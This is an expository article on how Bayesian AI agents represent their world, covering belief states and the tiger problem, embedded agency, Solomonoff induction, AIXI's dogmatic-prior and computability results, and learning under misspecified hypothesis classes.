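# Probabilistic world-models of AI agents: how an agent represents its environment and itself

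## How a Bayesian agent represents its world

A Bayesian agent is a mathematical model of a decision-maker that does not know which world it is in. The agent assigns a probability to each world it considers possible, revises those probabilities by Bayes' rule as observations come in, and takes the action with the best expected result. The part of the agent that predicts is its world-model.

The mathematics works for an agent that is outside its world and can represent every hypothesis about it. A deployed AI system is smaller than its world, runs on hardware inside it, and interacts with people and programs that make predictions about the system. Researchers who study world-models in AI safety are trying to find out how much of the Bayesian account still holds for an agent inside its world, and whether that much could support a safety guarantee.

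### Actions, observations and beliefs

At each step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and the environment returns an observation $o_t$, which includes a numerical reward $r_t$. The history $h_t = a_1o_1a_2o_2\ldots a_to_t$ lists all actions and observations up to step $t$. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid h)$ that the agent takes action $a$ after history $h$. An environment $\nu$ gives the probability $\nu(o \mid h, a)$ of observation $o$ when the agent takes action $a$ after history $h$, so this one function has to account for physics, sensor noise and other people.

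The agent does not know the true environment. It starts with a hypothesis class $\mathcal{M}$, a possibly infinite list of candidate environments, and a prior $w(\nu)$ that gives each candidate a positive weight, the weights summing to 1. Bayes' rule then turns the prior into a posterior, one observation at a time:

$$w(\nu \mid h_t) = \frac{\nu(o_t \mid h_{t-1}, a_t)\, w(\nu \mid h_{t-1})}{\sum_{\nu' \in \mathcal{M}} \nu'(o_t \mid h_{t-1}, a_t)\, w(\nu' \mid h_{t-1})}$$

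A candidate gains weight if it made the actual observation more probable than its rivals did on average. Suppose a lever pays out either 80% of the time or 20% of the time, and the agent starts at even odds. One pull that pays moves the first hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.8. The forecast for the next pull averages over both hypotheses, 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. In general the agent predicts with the mixture

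$$\xi(o \mid h, a) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu \mid h)\, \nu(o \mid h, a).$$

To choose between policies the agent needs a score for them. The value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ is the expected sum of future rewards, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards and keeps the sum finite:

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_t) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k} \,\Big|\, h_t\Big], \qquad V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_t) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu \mid h_t)\, V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_t).$$

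The agent can use only the second formula, because it averages over environments by their posterior weight. A Bayes-optimal policy maximises this average and needs no separate exploration rule, because the value of an action that helps identify the environment includes the gain from the better choices it makes possible later.

In every environment $\nu$, the action stands to the right of the conditioning bar. This is a large assumption, because it means the agent treats its own action as an input to the world and never as an event in the world that it might predict or learn from.

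### What "world-model" means

AI researchers use "world-model" for several different things. In *WoW* (2025), a paper on embodied AI, it is a learned function that predicts the next state from the present state and an action. *From Masks to Worlds* (2025) traces the term from a compact learned simulator, which Ha and Schmidhuber proposed in 2018 for an agent to plan with, to today's "world simulators", which generate 3D scenes, videos or playable games. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025), Li, Viégas and Wattenberg say a network contains a world-model when some simple function, such as a linear one, recovers a simplified state of the world from the network's internal activity. Their definition doesn't require simulation, and they leave the effects of actions to future work. In their view, even a program that predicts tic-tac-toe positions perfectly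 has no model of the game if it uses a lookup table.

In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory finds no consensus on what "world model" means. The team traces part of the disagreement to whether researchers prioritize understanding the present or predicting the future, and itself prioritizes understanding. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, takes a broader view, allowing that even a policy may implicitly contain a model of the world.

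Here, an agent's world-model is whatever in the agent determines its predictions of what will happen, including what follows from each action. This is close to the usage in agent foundations, the part of AI safety research that studies idealised agents. The field's reference page *World model* describes the model's purpose as letting the agent predict the outcomes of actions it could take. A world-model can take any form, even a lookup table inside an agent, but a video generator that accepts no actions as input does not qualify, however lifelike its output, because it cannot predict what follows from each action. The Bayesian agent's world-model is the mixture $\xi$, which consists of the hypotheses and their current weights.

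### Hidden states and the belief state

A history gets longer with every step, and the agent described so far needs all of it. In environments with more structure, the agent can need less information.

A Markov decision process (MDP) has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s,a,s')$ for the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward function $R(s,a)$. The agent sees the state at every step. What happens next depends only on the current state and action, which is the Markov property, and so the past has nothing to add. The best achievable value satisfies

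$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V^*(s')\Big],$$

and an agent acts optimally if it takes the maximising action in whatever state it finds itself.

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) hides the state. The agent gets an observation instead, with probability $O(s',a,o)$ for observation $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, describe a robot lost in an office building. It is almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. If it simply assumes the likelier floor, it may act badly on the other one, and it may do better to stop and read a sign. To weigh that option the robot has to keep track of how unsure it is. It therefore carries a belief state $b$, a probability for every state given the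 history, and updates it after each step:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The sum moves the old belief forward through the transition function. The factor $O$ reweights the result by the new observation, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. Kaelbling and colleagues run the update on a corridor of four cells, with a goal in the third. A move goes the intended way with probability 0.9 and the opposite way otherwise, and the agent stays where it is if a wall blocks the move. The agent starts equally likely to be in cell 1, 2 or 4. After it moves east and does not see the goal, its probabilities for cells 1 to 4 are 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. Not seeing the goal is evidence that the agent is not in cell 3, so the update removes the probability that the move carried there, including most of what began in cell 2.

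An agent can act optimally using only its belief state $b$. A plan $p$ fixes what the agent does after each possible future observation. Starting from state $s$, the plan has an expected value $V_p(s)$, which by the Markov property does not depend on how the agent got there. Since the agent does not know the state, it values the plan at $\sum_s b(s)V_p(s)$. Two histories that lead to the same $b$ therefore give every plan the same value, so the same plan is optimal for both. This makes $b$ a sufficient statistic for the history, which the agent can discard without losing any expected value. The POMDP becomes an ordinary MDP whose states are beliefs, although there are now infinitely many of them.

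All this assumes that the agent knows $T$ and $O$. If it does not, the history remains useful even when the state is fully observed, as Zhu points out, because past transitions are evidence about how the environment works. A Bayesian agent can handle this with the same method by treating the identity of the environment as one more hidden state, which never changes. The posterior over $\mathcal{M}$ then becomes part of the belief.

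### The tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the theory with a problem small enough to solve by hand. An agent faces two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a reward. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. The agent can also listen, which gives −1 and correctly identifies the tiger's door 85% of the time. After the agent opens either door, the tiger moves behind a random door and the problem starts again.

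Let $p$ be the agent's probability that the tiger is on the left. Opening the right-hand door is worth $10p - 100(1-p) = 110p - 100$. At the start $p = 0.5$, and opening either door is worth −45. Now the agent listens and hears the tiger on the left. Bayes' rule gives

$$p = \frac{0.85 \times 0.5}{0.85 \times 0.5 + 0.15 \times 0.5} = 0.85.$$

A second sound from the left raises this to $0.85^2/(0.85^2 + 0.15^2) \approx 0.97$.

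| Sounds heard, all from the same side | Belief that the tiger is there | Value of opening the other door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.97 | +6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | +9.4 |

After one sound, the agent is probably right about where the tiger is, but it should still leave the doors shut because a 15% chance of losing 100 outweighs an 85% chance of gaining 10. If $p$ is the probability that the agent is right, opening the other door is worth $110p - 100$ on average. Listening is worth −1, so even with only one step left, the agent should listen unless $p$ is above 0.90. An agent that acted on the most probable state would open the door after one sound and lose 6.5 on average.

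With an unlimited horizon, the optimal policy is to keep listening until the agent has heard two more sounds from one side than from the other. With these payoffs, a round takes about 2.7 listens and nets about +4 on average. Waiting for a lead of three would be safer and net about +5.2 per round, but the rounds would be longer, so the average per step would fall from about 1.08 to 0.98. A short horizon can make the agent more cautious. With exactly two steps to go, the best policy never opens a door first, because opening would reshuffle the tiger and leave the agent ignorant of its location for the last move.

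The formalism doesn't treat listening as a special, information-gathering kind of action. Listening is valuable only because it improves later choices. Its value also depends on how accurate it is. When Kaelbling and colleagues cut the accuracy from 85% to 65%, the agent had to wait for a lead of five observations.

### Three assumptions

The tiger agent does well because the setting grants it three things that its designers may not be able to grant a real system.

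Realizability is the assumption that the true environment $\mu$ belongs to $\mathcal{M}$ and so has positive prior weight, $w(\mu) > 0$. Bayes' rule multiplies prior weights by likelihoods, so a candidate with zero prior weight stays at zero whatever the agent observes. Kaelbling and colleagues make a stronger assumption, that the agent has a complete and correct model of the dynamics, and their result that the belief state gives the true probabilities depends on it. Suppose the agent is certain that listening is 85% accurate, but the real figure is 65%. After two sounds from one side, it assigns probability 0.97 to the tiger being there, when the correct figure is about 0.78. It opens the other door expecting an average reward of +6.7, but the true average is −14.7. If it had given both accuracies some prior weight, it could have discovered the error. *Embedded World-Models*, from the Machine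 Intelligence Research Institute, warns that the posterior can swing back and forth forever if the true environment is not in $\mathcal{M}$.

The Bayesian model assumes that an agent can do unlimited computation. Applying Bayes' rule requires $\nu(o \mid h,a)$ for every hypothesis at every step, and choosing a policy requires the value of every plan. The tiger problem has three actions and two observations, so a plan for $t$ steps has to settle $2^t - 1$ choices. That makes 27 plans for two steps, 2,187 for three and 14,348,907 for four. Good algorithms discard most of these early, but they do not change the assumption. MIRI call it logical omniscience, meaning that a Bayesian agent knows all the consequences of its beliefs. A real system might have the correct laws of physics in memory and be unable to work out what they imply for the next observation. Probability theory has no standard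 way to represent that kind of ignorance.

The third assumption is that the agent is outside the world. It is easy to miss because it is implicit in the tiger problem. When the agent opens the wrong door, it loses 100 points, but the tiger can't affect anything except the score, so at the next step the agent faces two closed doors and can reason as well as before.

### Dualistic and embedded agents

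*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls such an agent dualistic, meaning that it exists apart from its environment and interacts with it only in set ways. The paper's example is Alexei, who plays a video game by pressing buttons and seeing the pixels that result. He can hold the whole game in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that single-agent reinforcement learning usually assumes this clean separation. The assumption is accurate enough for a program that plays chess.

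Demski and Garrabrant's other character, Emmy, is an embedded agent, meaning that she lives inside the environment she is trying to influence. They give four features that set her apart from Alexei, each of which undermines a different part of the formulas above.

- She has no well-defined input and output channels. The symbols $a_t$ and $o_t$ presuppose a boundary that signals cross, and physics does not supply one.
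- She is smaller than her environment. She cannot store one exact hypothesis $\nu$, let alone a class of them, and since she is part of the world, an exact $\nu$ would have to include an exact model of Emmy.
- She can reason about herself and improve herself. Her action is now one more fact that her world-model may predict, and it no longer sits safely to the right of the bar. If she becomes certain that she will not take some action, the probability of any outcome given that action is 0/0.
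- She consists of parts, of the same kind as the rest of the world. The tiger can damage the machinery that computes her beliefs, and some of her own parts may end up working against the others.

Idealised agents with enormous computing power also have this problem. AIXI's hypotheses cover all computable environments, but AIXI itself is uncomputable, so under its own hypotheses nothing like AIXI could exist in the world. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) set out to prove that the failures critics commonly allege do occur. They concentrate on a variant of AIXI that uses a single joint distribution over actions and observations, so that the agent also predicts its own behaviour.

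Demski and Garrabrant warn against treating the four features as separate problems to fix one at a time. For example, Emmy can improve herself only because she is made of parts. And a world sufficiently larger than Emmy may contain a second copy of her. Both copies would then make the same decision, and it would be unclear which copy's decision is her output.

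## Solomonoff induction and AIXI

A Bayesian agent cannot learn a hypothesis that has no prior weight. One response is to give some weight to every hypothesis a computer program can express. Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior of this kind in 1964, and in 2000 Marcus Hutter added actions and rewards to it and named the resulting agent AIXI. No computer can run either exactly, but they are useful as a limiting case. If an agent with unlimited computation and such a wide hypothesis class still goes wrong, the cause must be something other than too little computation or too few hypotheses.

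### Programs as hypotheses

Suppose for now that the agent takes no actions. It watches a stream of bits $x_1x_2x_3\ldots$ and predicts the next one. A hypothesis is a program that prints such a stream. The programs run on a universal machine $U$, which can imitate any other computer given the right program. In Solomonoff's theory, $U$ is a monotone machine, which reads its program and prints its output one bit at a time and never erases what it has printed.

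If fair coin flips supply the program, a particular program $p$ of $|p|$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-|p|}$. The universal prior of a string $x$ is the probability that the machine then prints something beginning with $x$:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-|p|}$$

Here $x*$ means any output that starts with $x$, and the sum counts each program only up to the bit that completes $x$. A 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit program about one in a million. A string of a million zeros has a high prior probability because a short program prints it. A sequence of a million coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, so its prior probability is far lower. The sum also covers hypotheses that involve chance, because a short fixed program can read further random bits and use them as noise.

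Some programs print a few bits and then compute forever without printing another. Their weight counts towards $M(x)$ but towards neither continuation, so $M(x0) + M(x1)$ can be less than $M(x)$. A function that loses probability in this way is called a semimeasure. These programs can't all be removed beforehand, because the undecidability of Turing's halting problem means that no general method can decide whether a program will ever print again. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, mention that the missing probability can be read as the chance that the environment ends or the agent dies, but they treat it as a technical trick. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, is sceptical of such readings. He asks why, if a bit stream can encode any prediction problem, it should not also encode the end of the world.

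A program can approximate $M(x)$ from below by running all programs in parallel and adding $2^{-|p|}$ to a running total whenever a program $p$ prints an output that starts with $x$. The total never decreases, and it converges to $M(x)$. But an observer can't tell at any stage how much further it will rise, since a short program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may print $x$ on the next one. Functions that a program can approximate from below are called lower semicomputable.

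The universal prior is also a Bayesian mixture of the kind the agent already uses. Take every lower semicomputable semimeasure $\nu$ and weight it by its Kolmogorov complexity $K(\nu)$, the length of the shortest program that specifies it:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x)$$

This agrees with $M$ up to a constant factor. A program can list all the lower semicomputable semimeasures, and their mixture is itself one of them. Proper, computable probability distributions would be a tidier class, but no program can list them all without also listing things that are not computable distributions.

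The mixture's forecasts, however, are not computable, and no computable predictor can eventually learn every computable sequence. Sterkenburg gives a short version of Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument for this. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by choosing, at each step, a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it.

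### The error bound

Let $\mu$ be the distribution that really generates the stream, and let $w$ be its weight in the mixture. All the terms in the sum for $\xi$ are non-negative and one of them is $w\,\mu(x)$, so for every string

$$\xi(x_{1:n}) \ge w\,\mu(x_{1:n}), \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \ln\frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{\xi(x_{1:n})} \le \ln\frac{1}{w}.$$

The first inequality is called dominance, and the main learning result needs almost nothing else. By the chain rule of probability, the logarithm on the right is a sum with one term for each step, $\ln\big(\mu(x_t \mid x_{<t})/\xi(x_t \mid x_{<t})\big)$. Average each term over the streams that $\mu$ generates, and it becomes the expected relative entropy $d_t$ between the true probabilities and the forecast. Relative entropy is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree. So

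$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}[d_t] \le \ln\frac{1}{w} \quad\text{for every } n.$$

The right-hand side does not grow with $n$, so the bound holds over all time. Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* shows that the squared error at each step is at most $d_t$, so the total expected squared error has the same bound.

If the true distribution has weight $2^{-20}$, the ceiling is $20 \ln 2 \approx 13.9$ nats (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). In expectation, the forecast for a given symbol is then wrong by more than 0.1 on at most about 1,390 of infinitely many steps. The bound does not determine when those steps occur, so a bad forecast can still follow a long run of good ones.

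Sterkenburg derives a related bound that holds on every individual stream, whether or not any hypothesis is true. A forecast's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The mixture's total loss exceeds that of any hypothesis in the class by at most $-\log w$, where $w$ is that hypothesis's weight in the mixture. For a weight of $2^{-20}$, this is 20 bits. If the hypothesis predicts the stream with certainty, its own loss is zero, so the mixture's total loss is at most 20 bits. Each wrong guess adds at least one bit, because the mixture gave the actual outcome a probability of at most one half, so it can guess wrongly at most 20 times.

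David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem in 1962 about the whole future rather than the next step. Let $P$ be the true distribution and $Q$ the agent's, and suppose that $Q$ gives positive probability to every event to which $P$ does. Then with $P$-probability 1,

$$\sup_{E}\,\big|P(E \mid x_{1:t}) - Q(E \mid x_{1:t})\big| \to 0 \quad\text{as } t \to \infty.$$

The event $E$ can concern the infinite future, for example that no 1 will ever appear again. Statisticians call this convergence the merging of opinions, because two agents whose priors both meet the condition will eventually make nearly the same forecasts. Dominance is a stronger condition, as Wyeth and Hutter point out. The theorem gives no rate of convergence.

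Both results are about forecasts and do not guarantee that the agent identifies the true hypothesis. If two hypotheses assign the same probabilities to everything the agent sees, their relative weights never change. This is harmless for a predictor, but it can matter for an agent, because the hypotheses may disagree about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

### AIXI's choice of action

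In AIXI's hypotheses, a program receives the agent's actions as input and prints observations, and it must print each observation before it reads any later action. For an agent that lives for $m$ steps, the action at step $t$ is

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{o_t}\;\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{o_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m}\,\big[r_t+\cdots+r_m\big]\sum_{p\,:\,U(p,\,a_{1:m})=o_{1:m}*}2^{-|p|}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right.

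- The last sum runs over every program that prints the observations $o_1$ to $o_m$ when it receives the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. These include the past observations, so a program that conflicts with the history drops out. That is Bayes' rule without its denominator, which is the same for every action and cannot change the choice.
- The bracket is the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life, if this particular future comes about.
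- The alternating sums and maximums handle planning. AIXI averages over observations, which it does not control, and maximises over actions, which it does. The nesting lets each later action depend on what the agent has seen by then.
- The outermost $\arg\max$ picks the action with the highest resulting value. AIXI takes it, sees the next observation and repeats the whole calculation.

With two actions and two possible observations, looking ten steps ahead means comparing $4^{10}$ (about a million) futures, each of which requires an infinite sum over programs. For an unlimited lifetime, Hutter discounts the rewards so that the total stays finite. As in the tiger problem, the agent gives up reward to gather information only when, given its beliefs, it expects the information to bring more reward later than it gave up.

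*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as optimal in the sense that it maximises expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. Another agent may do better in a particular environment, so the value of this guarantee depends on how good the weights are.

### Why good predictions do not ensure good actions

The error bound also applies along AIXI's own path, so as it acts, its estimate of its policy's value converges to the true value with probability 1. This convergence covers only the consequences of actions it takes. If AIXI always plays one slot machine, it learns that machine's payouts, but its beliefs about the machine next to it still come only from its prior.

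Trying the other machine may also be an irreversible mistake. Leike and Hutter describe an environment with two possible first actions, one leading to reward 1 forever and the other to reward 0 forever. An agent that takes the wrong action will soon predict its rewards perfectly, but it cannot use that knowledge to improve them. Unlike a predictor, which always has another bit to predict, an agent may lose its options while it is still learning.

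### The choice of machine and the dogmatic prior

Program length depends on the machine $U$, but the choice of machine has a limited effect on prediction. Any universal machine can run another's programs with a compiler, so changing machines adds at most a constant, the compiler's length, to the complexity of every hypothesis. A 100-bit compiler raises the error bound by at most $100 \ln 2 \approx 69$ nats.

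Sterkenburg objects that the constant can be arbitrarily large, and that two universal priors can make different predictions on the same sequence. He also doubts that the theory justifies Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, because the proof of convergence uses only dominance, not simplicity. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) supports this doubt by proving that some priors have the same dominance property without being Solomonoff priors. Simplicity does affect the size of $\ln(1/w)$, but how simple a hypothesis is depends on the choice of machine.

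For AIXI the choice matters far more. Leike and Hutter prove this by building what they call a dogmatic prior. Take any computable policy $\pi$, such as "do nothing", and a small number $\varepsilon$. Rescale values to lie between 0 and 1. Let $\nu$ be an environment that behaves exactly like the mixture $\xi$ for as long as the agent follows $\pi$, and gives reward 0 forever once it deviates. Now define a new mixture:

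$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

This prior still gives positive weight to every environment in the class, so it is a legitimate universal prior, and the error bound applies to it. But while the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ assign the same probability to every observation, so Bayes' rule leaves their posterior weights unchanged at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. Deviating from $\pi$ has value 0 if $\nu$ is true and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$. If following $\pi$ has value greater than $\varepsilon$, AIXI follows $\pi$.

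With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent assigns 99% probability to the threat. It will stay with a policy worth 0.02 even where another would earn 1, and no evidence it collects while following that policy can make it switch. Leike and Hutter's own example is a sequence-prediction task with a reward of 1 for each correct bit. If $\pi$ gets every third bit right and the others wrong, AIXI copies it and averages one third per bit, while random guessing would average a half. An agent that cares only about the next reward is unaffected, because the threat concerns later rewards.

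They also construct an "indifference prior" for agents with a fixed lifetime. Its machine scrambles the agent's actions with random bits before passing them on. Averaged over those bits, every action leads to the same observations, so every policy is optimal.

One might reply that nobody would choose such a machine. Leike and Hutter agree that these machines are unnatural, but no one has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring short compilers doesn't exclude the dogmatic prior. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bad machine needs only 7 extra bits to run the good one, and the compiler in the other direction is short when $\pi$ is simple. The requirement also presupposes a reference machine, which someone must choose in turn. Nor does the problem depend on some peculiarity of universal priors. Leike and Hutter extend it to Bayesian reinforcement learning generally, provided one may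 reweight the prior freely, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to classes that do not contain their own mixture. (The claim that someone could manipulate the universal prior from inside one of its hypotheses is a separate worry.)

The result undermines most earlier claims that AIXI is optimal. Legg and Hutter measure a policy's intelligence by the value it achieves under the universal mixture, so AIXI scores highest if the measure and the agent use the same machine. If they use different machines, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and a policy of doing nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Every policy meets this condition, because for any policy there are computable environments that reward it and penalize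 other policies.

### What exploration costs

A natural repair is to make the agent explore more than is optimal under its prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts for a while as if it were true. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, propose an agent that predicts its own future rewards directly and takes a random action a fixed fraction of the time. They prove that its value eventually stays within any chosen $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable value, if its prior gives positive weight to the true distribution of those rewards (a "grain of truth"). AIXI has no such guarantee. Kim and Lee cite a 2011 theorem by Lattimore and Hutter that, for any $\varepsilon$ below 1/4, every deterministic policy fails to meet this bound in some environment.

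Passing this test doesn't show that an agent does well, because the test compares the agent with the best policy available from its current position. An agent that has fallen into a trap where every action earns nothing still passes. Leike and Hutter make this criticism of a weaker, time-averaged version of the test. They add that BayesExp, an exploring agent that meets the weaker version, has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. Extra exploration overcomes dogmatism but exposes the agent to irreversible mistakes. This conflict disappears in some worlds where the agent can always recover. In ergodic MDPs, the ordinary Bayes-optimal policy converges to optimal behaviour if the agent's effective planning horizon grows without limit.

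### How uncomputable AIXI is

Uncomputability comes in degrees. A function is limit-computable if some program produces a series of answers that converges to the right one, even if it never indicates how close it is. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, argue that an ideal must be at least limit-computable to guide practical work, because an ordinary computer cannot even approximate anything harder. They classify Solomonoff's prior and several versions of AIXI by their degree of uncomputability. In the table, an oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions no program can answer.

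| What one wants to compute | Level that suffices |
|---|---|
| Universal prior $M(x)$ | Lower semicomputable |
| Forecast of the next bit from $M$ | Limit-computable |
| AIXI to within $\varepsilon$ of optimal, counting all rewards | Limit-computable |
| AIXI exactly, counting all rewards | Limit-computable with a halting oracle |
| AIXI exactly, with Hutter's original infinite-horizon value | Limit-computable with a stronger oracle |

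Forecasts are harder to compute than the prior because a forecast is the ratio of two approximations that both rise, and that ratio can rise or fall. Exact AIXI is harder still because two actions may have exactly the same value, and improving the estimates will never establish that they do. An agent that accepts any action within $\varepsilon$ of the best avoids this problem.

Hutter's original definition of AIXI also counts rewards only in futures that never end. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and the environment then stops, while another gives 0.01 and the environment continues forever without further reward. The original AIXI chooses the second action. Counting each reward as it arrives corrects this and also lowers AIXI's level in the arithmetical hierarchy.

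No version of AIXI is computable, and the proof resembles Putnam's. Suppose AIXI's policy were computable. Then there is a computable environment $\mu$ that gives reward 0 while the agent follows this policy and reward 1 at every step from its first deviation onwards. The hypothesis class includes $\mu$ with some prior weight $w > 0$. When AIXI acts in $\mu$, it learns to predict its own rewards, so its estimate of its future value falls towards zero and eventually below $w$. But $\mu$ is consistent with every observation, so its posterior weight is still at least $w$, and deviating is therefore worth at least $w$. An optimal agent would deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the policy is AIXI's.

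Limit-computability helps less in practice than the term suggests, because anyone who approximates a predictor this way must decide when to stop computing and act. Sterkenburg points out that if the stopping rule is computable, the resulting predictor is too, so it loses its universal guarantee. According to *From AGI to ASI*, brute-force approximations would need very rapidly growing computation for steady gains in intelligence.

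### AIXI outside its own hypothesis class

AIXI can represent every computable world, but it has no exact hypothesis for a world that contains AIXI. The environments in its class are all lower semicomputable, and the deterministic ones must be computable. A deterministic environment that contains a second, identical AIXI and outputs that agent's actions as observations is therefore outside the class, because AIXI is not computable.

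An AIXI agent alone in a computable world can still predict its observations, because the process that produces them is in its hypothesis class. The full history also includes AIXI's actions, and Wyeth and Hutter note that no hypothesis in the class generates that history. Realizability therefore fails for Joint AIXI, their variant that also predicts its own actions. Self-AIXI is also uncertain of its own policy, but its designers assume that the policies it considers include an optimal one. Reflective versions of AIXI use a special oracle to put the agent and its hypotheses at the same level of computability.

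Making AIXI finite does not by itself let the agent include itself among its hypotheses. An agent that tests every 20-bit program for up to a fixed number of steps has about a million programs to run. This may take a million times as long as running the slowest one, so the agent cannot be one of the programs it tests.

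## When the true world is not among the hypotheses

If an agent is not among the programs it tests, its hypothesis class leaves out every world that contains the agent, including the real one. Misspecification is the general term for having no true hypothesis in the class. Bayes' rule does not detect it. The probabilities of the agent's hypotheses still sum to one, and the posterior can look as confident as if one of them were true.

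### Why a small agent cannot assume realizability

Demski and Garrabrant observe that an embedded agent would need an exact model of itself, which would have to be as big as the whole agent. The agent might still store the true laws of physics, because a short description can generate a large world. But if it cannot evaluate a true hypothesis in time, it can never credit that hypothesis for its predictions, so the effect on learning is the same as if the hypothesis were missing.

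Diffractor (the pen name of Alexander Appel) and Vanessa Kosoy (2020) argue in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* that if an environment takes more computation than the learning algorithm does, no hypothesis the algorithm has enough computing power to use can describe that environment perfectly. A general-purpose AI's environment is the whole world, which includes the AI itself and possibly more complex AIs. For this reason, Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, considers the misspecified setting, where the true environment is not among the hypotheses, the most realistic one. Gelb includes self-modifying agents and interactions between several agents in this setting.

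Even when no hypothesis is true, the mixture's total loss still exceeds that of any hypothesis with prior weight $w$ by at most $-\log w$. Demski and Garrabrant suggest thinking of the hypotheses as experts and the posterior as the agent's trust in each. The agent will predict about as well as its best expert, however bad that expert is. They warn that almost any other guarantee can fail. Events to which the agent assigns 70% probability need not happen 70% of the time. Its estimates of averages and latent variables can be badly wrong, as can the causal structure it infers.

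### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

A small example shows some of these failures. Someone flips a fair coin repeatedly. The agent considers only two hypotheses, that heads has probability 1/3 and that heads has probability 2/3, and gives them equal probability at the start.

Each head is twice as probable under the second hypothesis as under the first, so it doubles the odds in favour of 2/3. Each tail halves them. After any number of flips,

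$$\frac{w(2/3 \mid h)}{w(1/3 \mid h)} = 2^{\,\text{heads} - \text{tails}}.$$

The exponent is a random walk that goes up or down by one with equal probability. After $n$ flips its standard deviation is $\sqrt{n}$, so after 10,000 flips an imbalance of 100 is typical. The odds are then $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, to 1 in favour of a false hypothesis. After that many flips, the agent has about a 94% chance of being at least 99% sure of one hypothesis or the other. It never settles on either, because a symmetric random walk returns to zero infinitely often. The odds keep returning to even and swinging from one hypothesis to the other.

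With a prior weight of 1/2 on each hypothesis, the agent's total loss still never exceeds that of the better hypothesis by more than one bit. But with 5,050 heads and 4,950 tails, the better hypothesis loses about 800 bits more than a forecast of 50% on every flip. If the hypotheses had included the fair coin, even with a prior weight of one in a million, the agent would typically have identified it as the true hypothesis within 500 flips.

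This overconfidence can cost the agent money. Suppose a ticket costs 60 cents and pays a dollar on heads. While the agent favours the 2/3 hypothesis, it values the ticket at 67 cents, so it buys and loses 10 cents on average. After the walk crosses to the other side, the agent buys the same ticket on tails and again loses 10 cents on average.

### The nearest hypothesis

The coin is a borderline case of a theorem that the statistician Robert Berk proved in 1966. Suppose the observations are independent draws from a true distribution $p$. For each hypothesis $\nu$, let $D(p\|\nu) = \mathbb{E}_p[\ln p(o)/\nu(o)]$ be its relative entropy from the truth. Under some regularity conditions, Berk's result is that the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses for which this quantity is smallest. For two hypotheses the reason is the law of large numbers. Every observation adds $\ln \nu_1(o)/\nu_2(o)$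 to the logarithm of the odds, and so

$$\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{w(\nu_1 \mid h_n)}{w(\nu_2 \mid h_n)} \;\to\; D(p\|\nu_2) - D(p\|\nu_1).$$

If $\nu_1$ is nearer to the truth, the odds in its favour grow exponentially. The fair coin is equally far from 1/3 and 2/3, at about 0.059 nats per flip, so the right-hand side is zero and only the random walk remains. If the coin instead lands heads 51% of the time, the odds drift towards 2/3, doubling about every 50 flips. This is why Berk's theorem guarantees only that the posterior converges to the set of nearest hypotheses, and it can keep shifting among them forever.

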